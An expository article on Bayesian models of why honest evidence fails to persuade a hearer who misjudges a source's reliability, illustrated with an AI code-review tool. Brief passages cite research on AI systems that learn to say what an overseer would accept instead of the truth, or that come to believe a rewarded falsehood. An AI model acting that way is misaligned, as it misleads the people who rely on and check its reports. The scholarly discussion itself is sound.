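# Trust-dependent persuasion: when honest evidence fails to change a hearer's beliefs

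## Honest evidence and the hearer's trust

Research on trust-dependent persuasion is about when true evidence, sincerely reported by a speaker, changes a hearer's beliefs. The speaker and the hearer can each be a person, an institution or a computer program. Even when the speaker is sincere and correct, the hearer's beliefs can stay the same or become less accurate because the hearer trusts the speaker too little, too much or in the wrong respect. Economists, philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have built models of how this happens. The problem matters in practice whenever an AI system reports to a person who must decide whether to act on the report.

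Suppose an AI tool at a software company inspects every proposed code change, and a human reviewer then approves or rejects it. The tool flags 90% of the changes that contain a security flaw and 10% of those that don't. The reviewer knows from experience that about one change in ten has a flaw, so her prior, the probability she assigns to a flaw before seeing the tool's result, is 10%. The tool now flags the change she is reviewing.

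Bayes' rule fixes how far this should move her, and it is easiest to use with odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{flawed}\mid\text{flag})}{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{flag})}=\frac{P(\text{flawed})}{P(\text{sound})}\times\frac{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{flawed})}{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{sound})}$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The prior odds are 1 to 9, so the posterior odds are 9 to 9, and a reviewer who fully trusts the tool ends up assigning a 50% probability to a flaw. Counting cases gives the same answer, since out of 1,000 changes the tool flags 90 of the 100 that have a flaw and 90 of the 900 that are sound, so half of the flagged changes have a flaw.

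A second reviewer thinks the tool flags changes at random. She expects it to flag half of the flawed changes and half of the sound ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her estimate stays at 10%. Both reviewers apply Bayes' rule correctly and differ only in the likelihoods they use.

There is a further complication, which is that the reviewer never sees the tool's finding, only a message about it. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, sets out the correction. If E is the finding and E_T the report of it, then for any hypothesis H

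$$P(E_T\mid H)=P(E_T\mid E)\,P(E\mid H)+P(E_T\mid \bar E)\,P(\bar E\mid H)$$

where the second term covers reports of a finding that never occurred, whether through a mistake or through fabrication. Suppose the reviewer accepts the 90% and 10% figures for the tool's internal check, but thinks that one message in twenty states the opposite of what the check found. The probability of a flag message is then 0.86 for a flawed change and 0.14 for a sound one. The ratio falls from 9 to about 6, and her posterior from 50% to 41%.

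### Sincere, true, honest and misleading

A statement is sincere if the speaker believes it, and true if it matches the world. Evidence is honest if the speaker reports it sincerely and as they found it. A speaker can report honest evidence in full or select only some of it, so each case must also specify whether the evidence was selected. A statement is misleading if it moves the hearer's belief away from the truth.

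Sincerity without truth is ordinary error. The tool takes a harmless pattern for a flaw and reports a flaw. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make the distinction exact for an AI system that answers questions. Its answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of the variable in question, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable on the system's own model of the world. A weather program with no measurement of sunshine can always offer its best guess, but it cannot always be right. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, draw the same line and point to a loophole in it: a system that earns rewards for a falsehood could satisfy a rule of honesty by coming to believe the falsehood. ("Honest" in both works means what "sincere" means above. As for what a program believes, Evans and colleagues suggest ascribing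 the beliefs that predict its behaviour where it acts competently.)

Less often, a speaker says something true without believing it. For example, a developer who wants to delay a colleague's release might call the change flawed while thinking it sound, only for it to turn out to have a flaw. A speaker can also be sincere and right about the conclusion but give dishonest evidence for it. For instance, a tool that has correctly identified a flaw might invent a log entry to prove it.

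Honest evidence can also mislead. When the tool's check fires on a sound change, the tool truthfully reports that it fired, and a reviewer who trusts the tool raises their estimate of the probability that the change is faulty from 10% to 50%. At the tool's error rates, this happens with one sound change in ten, without anyone behaving badly.

A hearer's belief does not show that the speaker is honest. Friedl and colleagues describe a system that learns to judge code from a human engineer's labels. Even if all those labels are correct, the system may learn either to predict which code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. The two policies give the same answers on everything the engineer judges well, but different answers when code fails in ways too subtle for the engineer to detect. The engineer would find all of the second policy's answers entirely convincing, including the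 wrong ones.

### How a true message can deceive

The standard formal account, in the economist Joel Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* (2020), distinguishes lying from deception by defining lying without reference to the hearer. In his model, a speaker observes the state of the world and sends a message, and the hearer forms a belief and acts on it. Some messages have an accepted meaning that the state is in a particular set. Such a message is a lie if the actual state is not in the set, true if it is, and the whole truth if the set contains only the actual state.

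Deception depends on the beliefs that a message produces. Write μ(·|m) for the hearer's belief after message m, and θ for the actual state. In Sobel's definition, m is deceptive if the speaker could have sent some other message n, one that leaves θ possible in the hearer's eyes, such that

$$\mu(\cdot\mid m)=p\,\mu(\cdot\mid n)+(1-p)\,\rho,\qquad 0\le p<1,\quad \rho(\theta)=0$$

Here ρ is a belief that assigns probability zero to the truth. The hearer's belief after m is therefore a mixture of ρ and what the hearer would have believed after n. With only two possible states, this just means that n would have made the hearer more confident of the truth than m does.

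In a variant of the code review example, a true message meets the definition. There are three possible states: the change is sound (90%), it has a flaw in the login code (5%), or it has a flaw in the payment code (5%). The tool has found a flaw in the login code but reports, "There is no flaw in the payment code." That is true. A reviewer who takes it literally rules out the payment flaw and rescales the rest, which leaves 94.7% on "sound" and 5.3% on the login flaw. Her probability that the change has any flaw has dropped from 10% to 5.3%. If the tool had named the login flaw, she would have been certain of it. The definition holds with p = 0.053 and all of ρ on "sound". Sobel calls such a message true but not the whole truth, and he cites work that calls the strategic use of truths to deceive "paltering".

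Sobel compares a message with the other messages the speaker could have sent, not with what the hearer believed beforehand. In the example, the probability of the login flaw rose slightly, from 5% to 5.3%, so the message would not count as deceptive under a definition based only on whether the hearer had moved closer to the actual state than her prior. Sobel considers a definition that starts from the prior and finds two faults: it can label a message deceptive when the message had no influence on beliefs, and it can leave a speaker with no way to avoid deceiving. The notion of a misleading truth starts from the prior because it concerns whether evidence helped or hurt the hearer on the question she has to decide, whatever else the speaker might have said. The two notions overlap but are not the same. Sobel's speaker also knows the state, which an error-prone tool does not.

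Under this definition, lies need not deceive. If everyone knows that letters of recommendation are exaggerated and discounts them accordingly, the letters contain lies but fool nobody. A speaker also cannot deceive a hearer whose beliefs do not respond to the speaker's messages. The reviewer who thinks that the tool guesses therefore cannot be deceived by it, but also learns nothing from it. Sobel has since moved from one definition to several. In a talk that UC Irvine listed as *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception* (2024), he matched each definition in a family to a class of preferences, so that behaviour is deceptive under that definition if and only if it harms every hearer whose preferences fall in that class.

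### Three quantities that go by the name of trust

Formal work uses "trust" for at least three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

One is perceived reliability. The simplest models assume that a source gives the correct answer with probability r and the wrong answer with probability 1 − r. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026), a study of how language models weigh testimony against their own prior answers, uses this description and takes r = 0.5 as the point where testimony carries no information. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* places the partly reliable source between a randomizer and a truth-teller. The hearer doesn't know r and has only her own estimate of it, q, so for her a report has the likelihood ratio q/(1 − q). In the example, the tool has r = 0.9, while one reviewer has q = 0.9 and the other has q = 0.5. A lawyer who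 discredits a witness in court lowers the fact-finder's q, and the testimony then has little or no effect on the fact-finder's belief, according to *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging* (2019).

Another is trust in the source's description. Evidence usually arrives with an account of how it came about, such as "this tool flags 90% of flawed changes and 10% of sound ones". Call that stated process σ. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, model a hearer who gives probability τ to the account being correct and 1 − τ to some other process ρ having produced the evidence. She then applies Bayes' rule to the mixture

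$$\tau\,\sigma(s\mid\omega)+(1-\tau)\,\rho(s\mid\omega)$$

where s is the signal she received and ω a possible state of the world. (This ρ is a way of generating signals, unrelated to the false belief in Sobel's formula.) A high τ is not a high opinion of the source's accuracy. A reviewer can be sure that a tool is exactly as mediocre as its documentation admits, or can suspect that a tool with superb advertised figures flags changes by some other method altogether.

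The remaining quantity is the weight on advice, β. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work with logarithms of odds, where Bayes' rule becomes addition. If the AI's evidence does not overlap with what the person already knows, then

$$\log(\text{posterior odds})=\log(\text{prior odds})+\beta\,\log(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

A person with β = 1 gives the adviser's report full weight, and a person with β below 1 shrinks whatever the adviser reports. Kong and colleagues argue that this shrinking is a habit of discounting, not a belief about the AI's ability, because the AI in their model communicates calibrated log-odds. A weak AI would seldom report extreme odds, but if it does, calibrated odds already account for its weakness. Under Bayes' rule, a person who accepts the report as calibrated should give it full weight, and someone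 who shrinks it anyway is behaving as though the odds were too extreme.

The three can be impossible to tell apart from a single flag. Suppose a flag moves the reviewer from 10% to 21%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 7/3. She may think that the tool is right 70% of the time (q = 0.7). She may think it equally likely that the documentation is right and that the tool is guessing (τ = 0.5). Or she may accept the documented figures but shrink their effect (β ≈ 0.39). If the vendor then announces a version that flags 99% of flawed changes and 1% of sound ones, a flag would take her from 10% to 92% under full trust. If her q, τ and β don't change, she stays at 21% with q, reaches about 25% with τ, and reaches about 40% with β.

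The remedies also differ. Perceived reliability is a belief about how often the source is right, so showing the hearer how the source's past reports compared with outcomes can correct it. Trust in the description is a belief about whether the source is what it claims to be, so better accuracy figures from the same source do little to raise it in a hearer who doubts the figures. Weight on advice can stay low even when a person knows the tool's accuracy, so teaching her the accuracy may change nothing.

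Outcomes are not always available. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) treats learning from outcomes as fairly unproblematic, since one can count how often a pregnancy test reads positive when the person turns out to be pregnant. Without outcomes, the hearer has to revise both her belief in the claim and her belief in its source from the same reports, which is much harder.

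### Failed persuasion and misleading truth

Trust is calibrated when it matches the facts about the source. Under-trust is less trust than those facts support, and over-trust is more. Honest evidence can fail in two ways. In failed persuasion, true evidence leaves the hearer's belief where it was, or moves it much less than it should. For example, the tool correctly reports a flaw in a change, but the reviewer still puts the chance of a flaw at 10%. In a misleading truth, a true statement moves the hearer's belief in the wrong direction, as when the remark about the payment code lowered the reviewer's estimate of the chance of a flaw in a change that did contain one.

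Both failures are worse for a reviewer, because she has to decide whether to approve or reject a change. Suppose she rejects any change she thinks is more than 30% likely to be flawed. If the tool's flag roughly doubles her estimate to 21%, she still approves the change, and the result for the company is the same as if she had ignored the tool.

Across 1,000 changes, a reviewer who gives the tool no credence approves everything, including the 90 flawed changes that the tool caught. This is under-reliance, which means rejecting an adviser's correct output. A reviewer who trusts the tool fully rejects all 180 flagged changes, 90 of which are sound. Those 90 rejections count as over-reliance, which means accepting incorrect output, even though her trust is exactly calibrated and her threshold may be sensible. Kong and colleagues call the cases where only the AI is right "exploitable" and the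 cases where only the person is right "dangerous". A reviewer who could tell these cases apart would need no general policy towards the tool, but she usually cannot. Evans and colleagues observe that people who cannot reliably separate truths from falsehoods will also disbelieve some truths when they disbelieve falsehoods. When a person has the final say, an AI system's honest warning can stop a flawed change only by affecting what that person believes.

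## What honest evidence does when its reliability is misjudged

A hearer who updates by Bayes' rule has good reason to welcome honest evidence if she judges the reliability of its source correctly. Theorists have proved this for the quality of her decisions, the probability she gives to the truth, and her disagreements with other people. Each proof has a step that requires her likelihoods to match the real ones or someone else's, and that step fails if she misjudges the source.

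### Good's theorem on free evidence

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that anyone should prefer to decide with more evidence, which *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out. The proof concerns a person who has to choose one of several acts and loses nothing by looking at some evidence first. By her own probabilities, looking and then choosing has at least as high an expected utility as choosing straight away. The expected utility is higher unless the same act would be best whatever the evidence turned out to be.

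For the proof, write f(j,k) for the part of act j's expected utility that comes from the cases where the evidence has outcome k. Someone who doesn't look must pick one j for all the outcomes. Someone who looks can pick the best j for each outcome separately, and

$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k)\;\ge\;\max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

The inequality holds because a person who looks can always do what she would have done without looking.

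The code reviewer's 30% threshold for rejecting a change makes sense if approving a flawed change does 7 units of harm and rejecting a sound one does 3. Without the tool, she approves everything, and the 100 flawed changes in every 1,000 do 700 units of harm. With the tool, which flags 90% of flawed changes and 10% of sound ones, she rejects 90 sound changes and approves 10 flawed ones, for a total of 340 units.

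The function f contains the hearer's own estimates of the probability of each outcome under each hypothesis. Suppose the tool actually flags 60% of flawed changes and 40% of sound ones, but the reviewer still believes the better figures. She rejects everything it flags, including 360 sound changes, and misses 40 flawed ones. Her total loss is 1,360, nearly double what it was without the tool. Good's theorem still holds, but only for the loss she expects, which is 340.

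Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who anticipated Good's argument in 1931, distinguished actual gains from expected gains. According to Torsell's reconstruction of her paper, she argued that if a person's probabilities equal the real frequencies, more evidence actually brings gains at least as large as less evidence would. In another argument, she dropped that assumption and concluded only that the person's own expected gains are at least as large.

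Under-trust is less dangerous in this example. A reviewer who believes a tool's reliability is q = 0.6 when it is really r = 0.9 moves from 10% to 14% after a flag, which is still under her threshold, so she approves everything. She pays 700 instead of 340, the same as she would pay without the tool. In any choice between two acts, an under-trusted tool leaves her no worse off on average than having no tool if q lies between 1/2 and r and her prior matches the real base rate, because she then changes her decision only where a correctly informed reviewer would change it too.

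### The expected posterior on a true claim

Another theorem bears more directly on persuasion because it is about beliefs. If a claim is true, a hearer's posterior for it, averaged over the signals she might receive, is at least as high as her prior. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* (Francetich and Kreps, 2014) illustrates this with a die. Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that the die is loaded rather than fair. If it is loaded, a 5 has a 20% chance of coming up and each other face has a 16% chance. The die is in fact loaded, and she throws it once. There is an 80% chance that the throw misleads her, because any face other than a 5 lowers her probability that the die is loaded to 9.64%. A 5 would raise it to 11.8%. Her average posterior is 10.064%, slightly above her prior.

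In the proof, π is the hearer's prior for the true state, ρ_j is the probability of signal j in that state, and λ_j is the overall probability that she gives to signal j. Her posterior after signal j is πρ_j/λ_j, so her expected posterior is

$$\pi\sum_j \rho_j\,\frac{\rho_j}{\lambda_j}$$

The sum is never below 1. A signal raises her posterior when ρ_j is greater than λ_j, that is, when the true state produces it more often than she expected overall. Francetich and Kreps prove the bound from the concavity of the logarithm, and the same proof shows that the average logarithm of the posterior is at least the logarithm of the prior. The average gain in the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ρ's and the λ's, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and this divergence is never negative. Good had published the logarithmic result in 1965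 and credited it to Alan Turing.

The logarithmic version also limits the probability that a run of signals will sharply lower a hearer's confidence in a true claim. If she starts at 50%, the probability that her confidence ever falls below 1% is at most ln(0.5)/ln(0.01), or about 15%.

The symbol ρ_j appears twice in the sum, once as the rate at which signal j actually occurs and once as the likelihood that the hearer uses in Bayes' rule. If her likelihoods are wrong, the sum multiplies the real rate by a ratio she computed from different numbers, and it is no longer guaranteed to be above 1. Francetich and Kreps therefore assume "full (and accurate)" likelihoods when they apply the theorem to a sequence of signals.

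### What each side expects shared evidence to do

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) show in *Information Validates the Prior* when people who propose a test to settle an argument are right to expect it to persuade the other person. If Anne and Bob have different priors, and each knows the other's prior and how the test works, Anne expects Bob's posterior mean to move, on average, towards her prior mean without passing it. She expects a more informative test to move it further. (One test is more informative than another if adding noise to its results could reproduce the other's.) Bob has the same expectations about how Anne's posterior mean will move towards his prior mean. Both therefore expect the test to reduce their disagreement, although a particular result can increase it.

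The idea is easiest to see for a claim that is either true or false. Let a and b be Anne's and Bob's priors for the claim, with a above b. Let h₁ be Bob's average posterior if the claim is true and h₀ his average posterior if it is false. Bob cannot expect to change his own mind in a particular direction, so bh₁ + (1 − b)h₀ = b. Anne weights the same two averages by a instead of b, so

$$E_{\text{Anne}}[\text{Bob's posterior}]-b=(a-b)(h_1-h_0)\ge 0$$

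Her expectation for Bob doesn't exceed a either, because Bob's posterior is below hers after every result and hers averages to a.

The argument assumes that Bob uses the same likelihoods as Anne. She computes h₁ and h₀ from how she thinks the test behaves. If Bob interprets its results differently, his posteriors need not average to b under her likelihoods. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, states this assumption explicitly when she restates the theorem. Anne and Bob must have common knowledge of the likelihoods, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Liang also notes that the two expectations are subjective and that at most one can be correct.

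With more than two possible states, the theorem also needs an ordering condition, roughly that higher results always favour higher states. Kartik and colleagues give a counterexample that can easily be adapted to code review. Anne is sure that a change is harmless, and Bob thinks it has either a minor flaw or a serious one. They run a test that they both fully understand, which detects only minor flaws. It finds none, as Anne expected, and Bob concludes that the flaw is serious.

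### The same evidence with the wrong likelihoods

Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a change has a flaw, while the reviewer puts the probability at 10%. They run a check that gives the right answer with probability r = 0.9, whether or not there is a flaw. The developer knows r, but the reviewer estimates it as q. The developer therefore expects the check to return "flawed" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The figures below are new calculations from Bayes' rule, not published results.

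| Reviewer's q | Her posterior after "flawed" | Her posterior after "sound" | Developer's expectation of her posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.001 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

If the reviewer knows the check's reliability, the developer can expect the check to close much of the gap between their views. If she puts its reliability at q = 0.6, he can expect it to close almost none of the gap, even though the check is just as good. At q = 0.3, she thinks the check is wrong more often than right, so she treats "flawed" as a sign that the change is sound. The developer then expects honest evidence to move her further from his view, so he would do better not to run the check.

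The result about true claims also fails. If the change has a flaw, the reviewer with q = 0.3 has an average posterior of 0.06, below her prior of 0.10. Over-trust can also lower the average posterior of a hearer who already believes a true claim. Suppose she is 90% confident of the claim and listens to a source with r = 0.6 that she believes has q = 0.95. A confirming report raises her confidence to only 99%, but a contradicting report, which she gets 40% of the time, lowers it to 32%. Her average posterior is 73%.

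The table also shows why a speaker has little reason to correct over-trust. The developer wants to persuade the reviewer, and he expects her beliefs to move further toward his if she overrates the check's reliability than if she rates it correctly, though the larger shift may not make her beliefs more accurate.

### When over-trust makes a single report harmful

To measure accuracy, take a hearer with an even prior and score her by squared error, which is the square of the gap between 1 and the probability she gives to the truth. Before any report her error is 0.5² = 0.25. After a report she gives probability q to whatever it stated. With probability r the report was right and her error is (1 − q)². Otherwise it was wrong and her error is q². The following derivation is elementary and is not taken from a published source:

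$$r(1-q)^2+(1-r)q^2=q^2-2rq+r=(q-r)^2+r(1-r)$$

The last form shows that the error is smallest when q = r. For the report to help, the error has to be below 0.25, which means

$$(q-r)^2<\left(r-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

For r above 1/2, this holds exactly when q lies between 1/2 and 2r − 1/2. The hearer may overestimate how far the source's reliability exceeds 1/2, but by less than a factor of two.

With r = 0.6, the report helps only if q is below 0.7. At q = 0.95 the squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.36, so the hearer would have been better off not listening, even though the source was honest and right more often than wrong. Her average probability for the truth still rises, from 0.50 to 0.59. She usually ends up closer to the truth than such weak evidence justifies, but in the remaining cases she is almost certain of a falsehood, which produces a large squared error.

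Over-trust is most dangerous when the source is weak. If a source has r = 0.6, a hearer who judges its reliability correctly reduces her expected squared error only from 0.25 to 0.24, while one who believes it completely raises hers to 0.40. Under squared error, a single report does harm on average only if the hearer's trust exceeds 2r − 1/2, so no amount of over-trust is harmful once r is 0.75 or more. Under the logarithmic score, which Turing's result uses, complete trust in a fallible source is never safe, because a single wrong report carries an infinite penalty. The two scores nearly agree for weak sources. At r = 0.6, the limit on trust is 0.7 under squared error and about 0.695 under the logarithmic score.

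A hearer who trusts the evidence too little, with q between 1/2 and r, is still always better off than if she had heard nothing. With r = 0.9 and q = 0.6, her error falls to 0.18. It would have fallen to 0.09 with q = 0.9, so she gets a little under half of the possible benefit.

### Many independent reports

Suppose the hearer now receives many reports on the same claim, each correct with probability r, independently of the others once the truth is fixed. She keeps the same q throughout. A correct report adds log(q/(1 − q)) to her log-odds for the truth, and a wrong one subtracts the same amount. The expected gain per report is therefore

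$$r\log\frac{q}{1-q}-(1-r)\log\frac{q}{1-q}=(2r-1)\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Liang shows that when the hearer knows the source's reliability, her belief converges to certainty of the truth. The small extension to a mistaken q is derived here. By the law of large numbers, the sign of the expected gain determines her long-run belief. When r is above 1/2, any q above 1/2 leads her to the truth, q = 1/2 leaves her belief unchanged, and any q below 1/2 leads her to near-certainty of the false alternative.

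How quickly a reviewer comes to believe a true claim depends on q, the reliability she assumes the reports have. If their true reliability is r = 0.9, her log-odds for the claim (using natural logarithms) rise by an expected 1.76 per report when q = 0.9 and 0.32 when q = 0.6. Starting at 10%, she needs about three reports to reach 95% in the first case and about sixteen in the second. When q = 0.3, her log-odds fall by an expected 0.68 per report, and after ten reports her typical probability for the truth is about 1 in 8,000.

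A speaker who faces mild under-trust may therefore be able to overcome it with more evidence, provided the reports are independent. Several reports based on the same evidence are weaker than the same number of independent ones, and repetition by one source does little to persuade a hearer who doubts its motives.

A higher q gives a larger expected gain in this calculation, so over-trust looks almost beneficial, but the average hides the risk that early reports will mislead the hearer. With r = 0.6, there is still about a one-in-four chance that most of the first eleven reports are wrong. In that case, starting from an even prior, a hearer with q = 0.95 will be at least 95% sure of a falsehood, while a hearer with q = 0.6 will be only 60% sure if the wrong reports outnumber the right ones by one.

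The reassuring result for q above 1/2 also depends on describing the source by a single number. Real detectors often have different error rates for true and false claims, and a hearer can be right about one and wrong about the other. Suppose that independent scanners each flag 40% of flawed changes and 10% of sound ones, but the reviewer believes that they flag 90% of flawed changes. Ten scanners examine a flawed change, and four flag it, which is the expected number. Each flag multiplies her odds of a flaw by 9, and each scanner that doesn't flag the change divides them by 9. Her odds therefore fall by a factor of 81, which takes a prior of 10% to about 0.1%, and more scanners would push it lower still. With the correct figures she would have reached 71%.

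Liang gives the general rule that hearers who have ruled out the true distribution of signals settle, in the long run, on the hypothesis whose predicted distribution is closest to the real one, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. A flag rate of 40% is closer to 10% than to 90% by that measure. The reviewer overestimated how good the scanners are at finding flaws, so scans that flagged nothing persuaded her when they should not have.

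### Hearers who are also unsure of the source

A hearer who is certain of q cannot conclude from the reports that it is wrong, even if she expects 60% of them to be correct and 90 out of 100 agree with each other. Liang describes such a hearer who sees only reports in favour of one claim. She becomes ever more certain of the claim, but she attributes the excess of favourable reports to chance and keeps predicting that future reports will favour it only at the rate q.

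More realistically, she would doubt her own figures a little. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, study two people who see the same unlimited sequence of public signals and are each slightly unsure how the signals relate to the truth. In their main example, each person thinks the share of signals favouring the true claim almost certainly lies in a narrow band around some value. Each also spreads a tiny probability evenly over all other shares, and a share outside her bands for both claims is equally likely whichever claim is true.

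Two reviewers read a very large number of reports, 80% of which say that a change has a flaw. The first reviewer has a band around 80%, so she sees what she expected and becomes nearly certain of the flaw. The second has a band around 75%, and 80% falls outside it. She concludes that the reports are uninformative and goes back to her prior, and further reports at the same rate don't change her belief.

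Before any reports arrive, each reviewer is nearly certain that she will learn the truth and that her colleague will not. If both start at 50%, each expects their beliefs to end up about 50 percentage points apart, even though they will see the same evidence. Anne and Bob could expect the opposite when they shared their likelihoods.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that it can be reasonable for a reviewer to discard reports because too many of them agree. They give the example of a university president who is considering a promotion and has been told by the department that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers in the journal would impress her and five would impress her more, but 2,000 would make her start to doubt what the department told her about it. Similarly, nuclear residue at three sites in a country suggests a secret weapons programme, whereas residue at every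 site suggests a fault in the measurements.

Their general theorem covers every standard model in which people know the signal frequencies, including models where both people expect the same frequency. Adding a vanishingly small amount of uncertainty to any of these models in the right way makes both people almost certain of lasting, substantial disagreement. Each person remains confident that she will learn the truth herself but loses confidence that the other person will.

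The theorem shows that such uncertainty can exist, but not that people have it. Acemoglu and colleagues find that, in a standard family of cases, the outcome depends on how much probability people give to frequencies far from the one they expect. Agreement still holds if that probability falls off quickly, as in a normal distribution, but disagreement persists if it falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution. The size of the disagreement depends on how differently the two people see the source. Their formula for one Pareto case (with exponent 2 and even priors) gives a lasting gap of about 26 percentage points when one person expects 90% of signals to be right and the other expects 60%, but only 4 points when they expect 80% and 70%.

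Heavy tails arise naturally when someone is unsure how variable a source is, so the unfavourable case is not contrived, but it may take a long time to appear. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that if the limiting model without uncertainty produces agreement, two people with sufficiently little uncertainty will hold nearly the same beliefs over a long middle stretch of signals, before finer differences in interpretation make their beliefs diverge. A reviewer who reads a few dozen reports may never get beyond that stretch, and for her, simply misjudging the source's reliability is probably the greater danger.

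## When the hearer suspects the source is not what it claims to be

In Acemoglu and colleagues' example, a reviewer stopped learning because she had not planned for the share of favourable reports she saw. A hearer can also start with a specific suspicion. Suppose the code reviewer believes there is an 80% chance that the vendor's tool works as described, flagging 90% of flawed changes and 10% of sound ones. She believes there is a 20% chance that the vendor, which also sells repair work, built the tool to flag everything. Her trust in the source's description, τ, is therefore 0.8.

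By her estimate, a flawed change gets flagged with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92, and a sound change with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 3.3 instead of 9, and her posterior probability that the change is flawed is 27% instead of 50%. Since 27% is below her 30% threshold, she approves a change that a fully trusting reviewer would have rejected.

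Her suspicion may be reasonable. If one vendor in five does sell a rigged tool and she can't tell which, 27% is the correct probability for a flagged change, and honest vendors lose influence because of the dishonest ones.

### The Bayesian axiom that distrust breaks

Noor and Yang ask how much of ordinary Bayesian reasoning such a hearer keeps. In their model, a person ranks bets on the state of the world, first with no evidence and then after a signal from a process that someone has described to her. Her rankings reveal her beliefs. Five axioms together hold exactly when she applies Bayes' rule to the process as described:

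- If she would prefer one bet to another after a signal from process A, and also after the same signal from process B, she prefers it when she knows only the odds that the signal came from A or B.
- When two bets differ only in certain states, her choice between them depends only on how likely the signal is in those states.
- Only relative likelihoods matter, so making a signal ten times rarer in every state leaves her beliefs after it unchanged. Noor and Yang call this homogeneity.
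- Adding the same amount to a signal's likelihood in every state makes it less informative, and this must move her beliefs towards her prior.
- Some described processes do change her mind. (This one is a technical condition.)

Noor and Yang argue that complete trust amounts to homogeneity in behaviour. They compare a text message asking for money from a family member with one from an acquaintance. An acquaintance is much less likely to ask, whether or not they are in need, so their request raises the suspicion of a scam. A second code tool makes the reviewer suspicious in the same way. It flags only 9% of flawed changes and 1% of sound ones, so its flags have the same likelihood ratio as the first tool's, 9. After a flag from either tool, someone who trusts both descriptions puts the chance of a flaw at 50%. The reviewer with τ = 0.8 puts it at 27% with the first tool and only 13% with the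 second, because a flag from a tool that should rarely flag anything is more likely to mean that the tool is rigged.

The main theorem drops homogeneity and keeps the other four axioms. The hearer must then apply Bayes' rule to the mixture τσ + (1 − τ)ρ, where σ is the described process, ρ is a suspected process that stays the same as σ varies, and τ is her degree of trust. If she also treats at least one described process as uninformative, her choices uniquely determine τ. They also determine ρ unless her trust is complete (τ = 1). The proof requires at least four possible states, but the formula also works with two.

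Multiplying all the likelihoods of a signal by a constant doesn't affect Bayes' rule, so the mixture can be divided by τ, which leaves

$$\sigma(s\mid\omega)+\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\,\rho(s\mid\omega)$$

For the reviewer, distrust adds 0.25 to the likelihood of a flag in each state. The first tool's 0.9 and 0.1 become 1.15 and 0.35, and the second tool's 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.34 and 0.26. Both ratios start at 9, but the first falls to about 3.3 and the second to about 1.3, because the same addition has a larger effect on smaller numbers. Distrust shifts the likelihoods before Bayes' rule rescales them, and both operations keep straight lines straight. Noor and Yang's proof works in the opposite direction, using a theorem from projective geometry to derive the form of the updating rule from the preservation of straight lines.

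The theorem also gives a way to distinguish τ from β, the weight on advice. A reviewer with a low β responds only to the likelihood ratio, so she treats the two tools' flags identically. The prominent non-Bayesian updating rules that Noor and Yang survey all satisfy homogeneity, so they also respond only to the likelihood ratio. An experimenter could vary how rare a signal is while holding its likelihood ratio fixed. A person who reacts differently to the rare signal is behaving like a Bayesian who doubts the source.

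### Surprising reports lower trust

The hearer learns about the source from the same report that tells her about the world. Write σ_p(s) and ρ_p(s) for the overall probability of signal s under each process, averaged over the states with her prior. Her trust after the signal is

$$\tau(\sigma\mid s)=\frac{\tau\,\sigma_p(s)}{\tau\,\sigma_p(s)+(1-\tau)\,\rho_p(s)}$$

A hearer's trust in a source rises if the signal was more likely under the process the source describes than under the one she suspects, and falls if it was less likely. Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that a tool for flagging flawed changes is honest, and expects an honest tool to flag 18% of changes and a rigged one to flag all of them. A single flag cuts her trust to about 42%, even if the tool is honest and the change really has a flaw. The flag would raise her belief that the change is flawed from 10% to 50% if she were sure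 the tool was honest, and would leave it at 10% if she were sure it was rigged. Averaging the two, weighted by her new trust, gives about 27%.

The loss of trust depends on what she believed beforehand. A developer who was already 90% sure of a flaw would expect an honest tool to flag the change with probability 82%. If he is as suspicious of the tool as she is, the flag lowers his trust only from 80% to 77%. An honest source therefore loses more credibility when it contradicts what people already think than when it confirms it.

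Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people judge a source by what it says. They started from a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in which a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one in effect flips a coin. In this model, any claim that the hearer thought less than 50% likely lowers the source's perceived reliability. In one experiment, 131 people rated the reliability of various characters from 0 to 10, before and after reading a claim by each. A nurse, for instance, recommended either plenty of fluids or valium for a severe cough. Unexpected claims lowered the ratings by about 1.1 points on average, and expected ones raised them by about 0.45.

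In a repeat of the study with 79 people recruited online, trust rose by a similar amount after expected claims (0.5 points) but fell by only 0.2 points after unexpected ones, and the data were compatible with no effect for the unexpected claims. The evidence that surprising claims reduce trust is therefore weaker than the evidence that expected claims increase it. The evidence for a reduction also comes from brief fictional stories containing claims like the one about valium, so it doesn't show how people treat an expert whose surprising claim is right.

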